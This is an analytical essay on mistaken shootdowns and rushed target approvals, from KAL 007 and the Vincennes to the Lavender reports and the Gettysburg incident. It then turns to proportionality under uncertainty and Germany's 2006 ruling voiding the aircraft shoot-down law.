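The best-known field reports of very short reviews come from Gaza, and they are disputed. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), they said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of militants, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. One source, quoted by The Conversation, said they would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Another, quoted by Common Dreams, spoke of "just a few seconds". Fortune could not verify the accounts.

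The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), it also told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* credits the Israeli military with procedures that promote critical use of such systems. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

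These accounts do not fully contradict one another. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on it, and what was typical can't be established from a few anonymous officers. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crucial decision came earlier, when commanders decided how much uncertainty they would accept.

The length of the list could have led to short checks. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The sources also said that officers mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man. That would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would not distinguish a militant from a male civilian, however long the officer spent on it. The sources put Lavender's accuracy at 90%. If that means one listed person in ten was not a militant, the list contained about 3,700 such people, and this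 check would have missed most of them if most were men.

Israeli personnel distrusted the machine in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, yet officers reportedly approved targets recommended by software in seconds during the war. One difference is that the experiment's participants did not have thousands of names waiting. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. An officer under that pressure could distrust the software and still approve its recommendation after 20 seconds. If the accounts are accurate, the shortage of time came largely from the number of targets the military wanted to process, whereas an approaching aircraft sets the deadline for the warship's operator.

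## Aircraft shot down by mistake

Investigators have reconstructed several mistaken shootdowns from radar tapes, flight recorders and interviews. Unlike the volunteers and cadets in the experiments, the people who fired had real weapons, and many believed an attack was under way. Some had only seconds to decide, while others had many minutes.

### Fighter pilots with time to look

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reopened its investigation after Russia released the flight recorders. According to its *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, Soviet aircraft failed to intercept the airliner over the Kamchatka Peninsula between about 16:40 and 17:08, Greenwich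 time. Fighters intercepted it near Sakhalin Island from about 18:00, and a missile hit it at 18:26. Soviet air defence therefore had an hour and three quarters to identify the aircraft, including up to 26 minutes with fighters near it.

Soviet commanders on the ground assumed that Korean Airlines Flight 007 was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. When it climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet during the interception, they took this for evasion, although airliners on long flights routinely climb as they burn fuel. ICAO found that nobody tried to reach the crew on the international distress frequency. The fighter pilot flashed his lights and fired a cannon, but the shells were armour-piercing and left no visible trail. The Soviet government later argued that the airliner had been flying without lights, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight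 007*, the fighter pilot had reported seeing them on.

According to the ICAO findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, the commanders nevertheless felt short of time because the aircraft was about to leave Sakhalin. The command centre therefore made no exhaustive effort to identify it, although some doubt apparently remained. If the Soviet commanders had waited, an intruder would have escaped, whereas an operator on the warship who waits may lose the ship to a bomber.

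The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said in interviews in the 1990s that he had recognised the aircraft as a Boeing by its two rows of windows, but that ground control did not ask about the type and he did not mention it. If his account is true, he identified the aircraft correctly by sight, but that information never reached the people who decided to shoot it down.

Visual identification failed over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone under the control of an AWACS radar aircraft. According to a timeline in The Virginian-Pilot, the F-15 pilots told the AWACS crew at 11:20 that they had entered Iraq, and two minutes later the lead pilot's radar locked on to a helicopter. It was flying low and slow, 40 miles away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase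 Occurrence # 77656*.

The pilots first tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an electronic signal and waits for a coded reply. They got no friendly reply because the helicopters were still using the setting for Turkey (Stars and Stripes, 1994). The pilots then flew past to look, and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Iraqi Mi-24s. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Mi-24s.

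The pilots could have turned and looked again, even though a fast jet passes a low, slow helicopter in seconds, and the helicopters posed no evident threat to the fighters. The pilots' expectations seem to explain the misidentification better than time pressure does. Nobody had briefed them that Black Hawks would be in the area, according to The Independent, and the helicopter crews were talking to the AWACS on a different radio frequency. By the time the pilots looked, they had reason to expect Iraqi helicopters, so the visual check was not really independent of the failed electronic one.

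The AWACS crew could have corrected them. It had tracked the Black Hawks until mountains hid the helicopters at 11:11, but its controllers were confused and did not pass this on. It was the crew's first mission in the region, and the Air Force's investigators found that the officer in charge was not qualified for duty. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the investigation focused on problems of command and control and identified a "chain of events" that began with the task force's failure to give its units clear guidance.

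Leveson, Allen and Storey use the Black Hawk case to argue that accidents come from inadequate control at every level of an organisation. The case fits that argument well, since several separate safeguards had failed before the pilots looked. The pilots' visual check was still an important last safeguard, because a pilot who was unsure after one pass could have held fire.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

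The case closest to the warship's is that of Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai with some 290 people on board. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to compare what the consoles had displayed with what the crew remembered.

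The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The tapes show an ordinary flight, climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor:

| Time | Distance from the ship | Recorded height | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
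| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | The crew reports it as an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The ship asks permission to fire at 37 km |
| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:54:05 | About 21 km | Over 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, said Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. At about 380 knots, or 195 metres a second, the aircraft needed 95 seconds to fly from 37 km away to half that distance.

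In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was actually climbing, as the petty officer's own console showed. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at a second console that also showed the height, and told investigators there had been "no reason to doubt" the sailors who reported it. The large wall displays the captain was watching could not show height.

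Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer was too sure of facing an F-14 to take in data that didn't fit. Operators may also have confused track numbers. The ship first called the airliner track 4474, then adopted another ship's number, 4131. A British ship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft far to the south-east, flying at 448 knots. Two operators on the Vincennes remembered the airliner at about 450 knots, well above its real speed. An operator who called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's data, but 4474 had left the system before the final reports of a descent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

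The F-14 label seems to have come from a brief IFF reply on a code that Iranian F-14s used. The operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the airport and did not move it as the airliner flew away. Investigators thought atmospheric conditions could have carried the reply unusually far from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a civil code throughout.

The Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, but got no answer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the airline crew for not listening. But investigators also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio that could reach civil aircraft, and retuning it from the distress frequency could take an hour, so the ship's crew couldn't quickly ask air traffic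 controllers about the flight.

At least two officers doubted that the aircraft was a threat. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers, the captain, raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 33 km away, judged that the aircraft was no threat because it was not heading for the Sides, it was sending out no fighter radar signals, and past flights had been harmless. The first reason did not apply to the Vincennes, but the other two did. Rogers had held fire at 37 km because the aircraft was sending out no fighter radar signals.

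The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle, it did not answer warnings, and he had very little time to decide.

Crowe's reasoning depends on the assumption that the aircraft was hostile "until proved otherwise". This reverses the rule of doubt, and it matched the orders for ships in the Gulf, which initially classed every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance. The rules of engagement also required positive identification, with an exception for an aircraft that showed hostile intent. An aircraft that flew towards the ship, ignored warnings and seemed to be diving could appear to meet the exception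 even if no one had identified it.

### Missile crews with a minute or less

American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. US Central Command later found that the system had misidentified the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

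Britain's board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were too broad. The Tornado did not reply to IFF, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had.

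According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, far more than the ten seconds or less that ARI cites in support of its minimum delay. The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. The shortage of time did contribute, because waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but the crew did not use all the time it had.

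The Defense Science Board found that the military identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Because of those exercises, Patriot crews had reason before the war to treat a missing IFF reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

By their commander's account, Iran's air defences had the least time of all. On 8 January 2020, a missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had left its airspace open to airliners. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

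Iran's accident investigators later gave a fuller account. The unit had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the required permission, and fired again about half a minute later.

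Having only ten seconds to decide may help explain the first missile, but it does little to explain the second, or why nobody checked the radar's alignment after the move, when there was no target and no need to hurry. Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, complained that Iran's report left important questions unanswered. The radar's misalignment is therefore less certain than the height data from the Vincennes, which came from the ship's own tapes.

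### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two people in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier's group that night. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble, and the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks.

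The IFF system was not working either, and the people on watch did not know it. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. Silence then makes the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet 50 times higher (100% ÷ 2%). If the system is broken and gets no replies at all, silence is equally likely from either and doesn't change the odds. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence of a missile.

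Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the crew also thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. Commanders had switched some jets from attack to air defence during the night, and not every unit had received the plan for defending the group. Operators labelled the returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough.

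The mistake was not corrected quickly even when there was more time. Soon after the first missile, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the second missile had missed and the ship had targeted a third jet, though it did not fire at it. Business Insider adds that there seemed to be confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended, and that tiredness may have played a part.

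Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision was wrong given all the information available, and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes their finding that action at several levels could have prevented it. This standard is stricter than the one Crowe applied to the Vincennes, when he asked what was in the captain's mind and found "no other prudent or responsible course". The later investigators also judged the Gettysburg's captain on what could have been found out about the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of practice. Neither review was a legal ruling, but the later one's standard is closer to the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

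### Losses in 2026

A US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, during the war with Iran. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

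The F-16 went down after several Iranian drone and missile launches, and a full investigation is under way. It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet before it went down (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

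On the day of Central Command's statement, the Pentagon announced that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side. The phrase therefore does not identify a cause, since it covers a pilot who misread a radar, a failed IFF system and a missile that locked on to the wrong aircraft. The statement also does not establish what the other crew saw or how long it had.

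Even less is established about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March. Toropin attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also cites sources who call the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire. Neither report explains how the mistake happened. One of the pilots ejected and was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

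Early official accounts deserve caution even when they are detailed. After the Vincennes fired, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings that the airliner had been flying slower, climbing, and inside the corridor.

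### How often time was the cause

The six best-documented cases compare as follows:

| Aircraft and deaths | Time available | Taken for | Failure of coordination | Failure of identification equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 (269) | Up to 26 minutes near Sakhalin | American spy plane | No call on the distress frequency | None known |
| Two Black Hawks (26) | Several minutes | Iraqi helicopters | Nobody told the pilots about the flight | IFF on the wrong setting |
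| Iran Air 655 (about 290) | Four minutes, with under one at the end | Iranian fighter | Nobody checked the report of a descent | IFF reply probably from another aircraft |
| British Tornado (2) | About a minute | Missile aimed at a radar | Battery lacked the wider air picture | No IFF reply, and software criteria too broad |
| Ukraine International 752 (176) | Ten seconds, by the commander's account | Cruise missile | Message to superiors did not get through | Radar not realigned |
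| US Navy Super Hornet (0) | Unclear | Cruise missile | Crew thought all friendly jets had landed | IFF not working |

All six cases involved a wrong expectation and poor coordination, and five also involved a failure of equipment or its settings. Time was very short in the cases of Iran Air 655, the Tornado and the Ukrainian airliner, but it was not the only cause in any of them. The Soviet commanders were also in a hurry, but only because they did not want the intruder to leave.

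Investigators may understate the effect of time, however, because part of their job is to recommend improvements, and a navy can repair a radio or rewrite a checklist more easily than it can slow down an aircraft. Time pressure can also combine with other causes. An operator with ten more minutes might have discovered the misaligned radar near Tehran, so it would be misleading to blame only the misalignment and ignore the ten seconds.

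Extra time prevents a mistake only if someone uses it for a check that can reveal what the aircraft is. With another minute, the Patriot crew would probably have seen the label change. The officer on the Vincennes needed only a second or two to look at the height on the console but, having no doubts, did not look. The F-15 pilots could have taken another minute and did not.

Many of those checks depended on preparation before the alarm. Someone could have set the Black Hawks' IFF correctly, given the Vincennes a second civil radio, or told the Gettysburg's watch about the broken equipment. These cases support the view that the most important decisions come early, but they also expose a weakness in it, because the crews were relying on preparations that had failed without their knowledge. An operator can safely apply a captain's criteria only after someone has confirmed that the sensors can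 still measure them.

### Decisions that nobody investigates

These cases can show how mistakes happen, but not how often hurried decisions go wrong, because navies rarely investigate a correct shot and even more rarely a correct decision not to fire. The judgement of the captain of the Sides is on record only because another ship shot down the same aircraft.

The six mistakes alone cannot show whether hurried decisions go wrong more often, because the total numbers of hurried and unhurried decisions are also needed. Suppose three of the mistakes came from hurried decisions and three from unhurried ones. If crews had made 30 hurried decisions and 3,000 unhurried ones, the error rates would be 10% and 0.1%. If the totals were reversed, the error rates would be too. Nor can the mistakes alone show whether expecting an attack makes an error more likely, because they leave out crews who had the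 same expectation and destroyed a real bomber.

Mistaken attacks are easier to overlook when they fail. According to Business Insider, a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake in February 2024, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The decision to fire was as wrong as if the missiles had hit.

Wrong decisions to hold fire attract attention when a ship is hit. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors before the ship fired. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait for an attack. Fourteen months later, the captain of the Vincennes was working under those revised rules. Rules revised after one kind of mistake can make the opposite mistake more likely.

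Some figures survive from the Gulf for decisions that did not end in disaster. American ships challenged aircraft 150 times between 2 June and 2 July 1988, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with this experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military, and would usually be right. But the figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge.

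Judging by the number of flights, a typical aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter. Ten civil flights were due to leave on 3 July, while Iranian F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there, and fighters of all kinds had flown about two a day in early June. The battle with the gunboats made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day, though nobody can say by how much. The crew had seen the civil timetable, but it showed flight 655 leaving 27 minutes earlier than it did.

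Challenging an aircraft can itself endanger it. On 8 June 1988, the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilots turned as the ship instructed and narrowly missed another civil aircraft. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. To learn how often crews decide correctly in a hurry, navies would also have to record the challenges that ended without shots or complaints, including how close each crew came to firing and why it did not.

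## Civilians on board and below: proportionality under uncertainty

The captain of the Vincennes had poor evidence that the approaching aircraft was a fighter, but he believed that he could lose his ship if he held fire. The rule of proportionality in IHL covers only the incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. Many people would use the word more broadly, to include weighing the danger to the ship against the danger to airline passengers. Although the IHL rule can prohibit a shot at a bomber, it can't make it lawful to shoot at an airliner.

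Falling wreckage can kill many people in a city, though at sea it would probably do no harm. Article 49(2) of Additional Protocol I applies the rules on attacks "in whatever territory conducted", so on its plain wording a battery defending its own capital must count the expected harm to residents below. The gap in the Protocol's coverage at sea does not affect these residents, because they are civilians on land.

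### Harm that may not happen

The delegates who drafted the rule chose the words "expected to cause" over "create a risk of". According to Schmitt and Schauss, the rapporteur of the negotiations could not explain the difference, although the chosen wording seems to require more certainty. Experts still disagree about how to count harm that is possible but unlikely.

Suppose a bomber's wreckage has a one in ten chance of hitting a school and killing all 200 people inside. The Harvard manual on air warfare defines "expected" as more likely than not, so the deaths do not count. Under the majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a text on the law of cyber operations, all 200 deaths count if the attacker reasonably expects the hit, and none count if the hit is merely speculative. Under the minority view, less likely harm needs less military advantage to justify it. Schmitt and Schauss side with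 the minority and multiply the harm by its probability, which gives 20 deaths.

They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attacks too much, while ignoring it would disregard a real danger to civilians. Multiplying the harm by its probability, as they propose, has another advantage: the result is the same however the commander divides up the flight path. Suppose ten such schools lie under the path, each with its own one in ten chance of being hit. A test that counts only probable harm would count none if applied to each school separately. Applied to the whole path, the same test would count harm, because there is a 65% chance that at least one school will be hit (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Multiplying gives 200 expected deaths in both cases.

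Multiplying probability by deaths has a drawback too. A 1% chance of 20,000 deaths, for example from wreckage hitting a chemical plant, also comes to 200 expected deaths, but a reasonable commander might be much more reluctant to take that risk than the average suggests.

Schmitt and Schauss would also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. The Pentagon's manual leaves out remote harm because such harm is too hard to predict. Mere inconvenience, such as a closed airport, does not count.

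### Uncertain advantage

The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which the British manual contrasts with "some pious hope" of a long-term improvement. Stopping a bomber on its way to attack easily qualifies, but the shot may fail. Schmitt and Schauss therefore multiply the advantage by its probability as well, and an attack breaks the rule when

Σ (VCIV × PCD) is excessive relative to VDE × PDE

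VCIV is the value of each civilian or civilian object that the attack could harm, PCD is the probability of that harm, and Σ means adding up the results. VDE is the value of the attack's desired effect and PDE is the probability of achieving it, as in the inequality for doubtful targets. Prosecutors in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina made a similar argument when they wrote that a target's value depends on the likelihood of hitting it.

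PDE includes the chance that the identification is right, so the advantage falls by more than half if that chance drops from 70% to 30%. On this formula, weak identification makes the test harder to pass, because the operator endangers people on the ground for an advantage that may not exist.

The word "excessive" gives attackers more latitude than a simple comparison of civilian harm and military advantage would. Schmitt and Schauss agree with the Harvard experts that it means "a significant imbalance", as judged by a reasonable attacker. Some delegates at the drafting conference worried that weighing the two would let a claimed military advantage override the protection of civilians, and Schmitt and Schauss call this concern fair.

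### Putting the passengers in the same sum

Schmitt and Schauss weigh the risk of misidentification separately from proportionality. A rival approach would count the passengers of a possible airliner in the proportionality assessment itself. This has some appeal because the operator can foresee that the passengers may die, and the British manual uses the phrase "foreseeable risk" to explain when incidental loss breaks the rule. Once the operator has made every feasible check, leaving the passengers out may also look like ignoring them.

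This approach conflicts with the text, because the passengers' deaths would not be incidental. Combining the sums would also protect the passengers less. Suppose a bomber would kill 300 people, an airliner would carry 200, and the contact has a 30% chance of being hostile. With a missile that works 90% of the time, firing would on average prevent 81 deaths (0.27 × 300) and kill 126 passengers (0.63 × 200). Measured in lives, the shot fails even the permissive inequality for doubtful targets, since 126 is more than 81. But it might pass a proportionality test, because 126 deaths caused against 81 prevented is arguably not a significant imbalance.

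A smaller problem with keeping the sums separate is that each one uses the whole benefit. If a commander values the benefit at 100, the risk to passengers at 90 and the harm on the ground at 90, the shot passes both tests even though the total harm is 180. Anyone who uses the framework should also look at the total.

### The 100 seconds over a city

Suppose a missile battery replaces the warship, in the middle of a city that extends 12 km in every direction. The aircraft appears 45 km away at a height of 10,000 metres, and the operator again has 100 seconds before it comes within 20 km.

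A heavy piece of wreckage takes about 45 seconds to fall from that height and, if air resistance is ignored, travels about 11 km forward. If the battery fires when the aircraft is 20 km away, the missile meets it at 16 km, and wreckage can land as close as 5 km from the battery, well inside the city. If the battery fires at 30 km, the missile meets the aircraft at 24 km, and even the pieces that travel farthest should land just outside the city. An operator who wants to keep the wreckage off the residents therefore has only 60 seconds.

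The danger to civilians comes from three different events:

- a hostile aircraft gets through and kills 300 residents;
- wreckage falls on the city and kills 20;
- the missile destroys an airliner with 200 people aboard.

The chance that the aircraft is hostile is 70%, and the missile destroys whatever it is fired at 90% of the time. The 20-second look works as before, leading to a figure of either 95% or 10%, and the operator then fires only at 95%. The expected deaths are:

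| | Fire at 30 km without a look | Look, then fire at 30 km | Look, then fire at 20 km | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft gets through | 21 | 29 | 29 | 210 |
| Wreckage on the city | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Passengers on an airliner | 54 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 35 | 48 | 210 |

The best choice is to look as soon as the aircraft appears and still fire at 30 km. An operator who reaches 30 km without having looked has a harder decision, because the duty to verify the target favours waiting and the duty to minimise incidental harm favours firing. On these figures, waiting leads to 13 more deaths on the ground and 8 more from attacks that get through, but it saves 48 passengers.

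The law treats the three rows differently. Only deaths from the wreckage belong in the proportionality calculation. If the aircraft is a bomber that would otherwise kill 300 people, 20 deaths from its wreckage are unlikely to be excessive. The passengers come under the rule of distinction and the duty to verify. The residents whom a bomber would kill are the hardest to classify. Destroying an enemy bomber is a military advantage whatever its target, but the treaty does not specify whether saving civilians on one's own side increases that advantage.

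Adding the rows together also raises the earlier problem with counting lives. At 20 km, with no time for a look, firing causes fewer expected deaths than holding fire if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 44%. If the bomber would kill 3,000 people, that threshold falls to 7%, but the proportionality rule does not authorise firing on a 7% chance that the aircraft is hostile.

### When everyone knows it is an airliner

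A hijacked airliner raises the question of what is at stake but not of identity, since nobody doubts that the aircraft is civilian and has passengers aboard. The authorities don't know what the hijacker will do.

Germany faced a small version of the problem on 5 January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre, and two fighter jets monitored the aircraft. After about half an hour, it became clear that the man was confused and acting alone. He landed after getting the telephone call to the United States that he had asked for.

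Two years later, Germany enacted an Aviation Security Act. Under Section 14(3), the defence minister could order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone would use it to kill people and if nothing else could prevent this. The air force first had to observe, warn and try to divert the aircraft. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision. They had standing because they flew often and might be aboard such an aircraft.

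The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared Section 14(3) void for two reasons. One was that the constitution let the armed forces help the German states deal with disasters, but did not give them the power to use military weapons in doing so.

The other reason was the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity. German law allows a statute to limit the right to life, but nothing can justify a violation of dignity. The judges held that a state that shoots down a plane to save people on the ground treats its passengers as "mere objects" of a rescue operation. The passengers are helpless, and the state decides alone whether they will live.

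The judges rejected several arguments for the provision:

- **Consent.** They called the idea that passengers accept this risk by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- **The passengers will die anyway.** A life has the same protection however little of it remains, and the authorities usually cannot be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- **The passengers have become part of the weapon.** The judges thought that this treats people as things.
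- **Citizens must sacrifice themselves for the state.** The judges left open whether such a duty exists, because the Act did not concern attacks that aim to destroy the state itself.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

### Deciding quickly on unsure facts

The judges also heard evidence about how little the minister would know. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that information from an intercepting jet is vague at best, even in ideal weather. The jet can't safely fly very close, and people can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. The association feared that the minister would give the order too early. A cabin crew union added that errors arise as messages pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation aboard can change in seconds.

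The judges accepted this evidence. They found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" implies that uncertainty made a forbidden act worse, and that better information would not have saved the provision.

The ruling therefore does not directly apply to the operator with a 70% label. The minister would knowingly kill passengers to save others, whereas the operator believes the aircraft is a bomber and risks killing passengers by mistake. The evidence about interception applies more readily. If a fighter pilot flying beside an airliner often can't tell what is happening inside, an operator with 100 seconds and a radar track should not expect to learn much about the intentions of those aboard.

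**Only attackers aboard.** The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only people who want to use it as a weapon. Attackers are responsible for what they start and can prevent the shot at any time by giving up their plan. Some doubt about their intentions is acceptable, because people who are wrongly suspected can easily show this after a warning by turning away or landing. This reasoning applies only if the authorities have no sign of uninvolved people aboard, so it would not justify shooting at a silent aircraft that may be an airliner.

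A shot at attackers must also be proportionate under German constitutional law, whose test differs from the IHL rule. The measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary (nothing milder would work as well) and reasonable overall. The judges considered wreckage when assessing reasonableness. They heard evidence that the air force should not fire when wreckage is certain to harm people in a densely populated area. They left that to be judged case by case and did not strike down section 14(3) on that ground. The provision was still void, even for aircraft with only attackers aboard, because the federal legislature had lacked the power to enact it.

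### Criticism of the judgment

Much of the criticism concerns treating dignity as absolute. The constitutional lawyer Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, welcomes the result but points out that the judges could have stopped after finding that the federation lacked the power to enact the provision. By relying on dignity, they also prevented parliament from restoring it through a constitutional amendment. Lepsius thinks a court should use such an all-or-nothing argument only as a last resort.

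Lepsius also sets out the case for the provision. Sacrificing the people on board may save a larger number on the ground, so a state that has to choose might choose the lesser evil. Otto Schily, the interior minister at the time of the Act, argued that the state's duty to protect people on the ground could require this.

The argument is hardest to answer if the hijacker is certain to crash. The passengers will then die within minutes whatever the state does, and holding fire only adds the deaths on the ground. The argument is weaker when the hijacker's aim is unclear. Suppose that 200 people are aboard and a crash would kill another 1,800. Shooting saves 1,800 lives if the hijacker means to crash, but kills 200 people who would have lived if the hijacker would have landed. On numbers alone, the state should shoot if the chance of a crash is above 10%, so it could kill everyone aboard when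 the hijacker would probably have landed. The judges' approach forbids shooting in that case, but it also forbids shooting when the crash is certain, and a critic can accept the first result without accepting the second.

Lepsius doubts that there would ever be a case in which the facts were certain. Aircraft often lose radio contact for harmless reasons. The air force would need about 15 minutes to raise the alarm and another 15 to reach the aircraft, which could cross Germany within an hour. Lepsius seems a little too confident here, since jets did reach the hijacker over Frankfurt, who stayed in one place. But the Frankfurt case supports Lepsius's larger point about uncertainty, because an early shot would have killed a man who was about to land.

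### What German law allows against drones

The dignity argument never applied to unmanned aircraft, but the armed forces still needed legal authority to shoot at them. In 2012 the Court's full bench relaxed its ban on using military weapons in domestic disasters, but only for events of catastrophic proportions.

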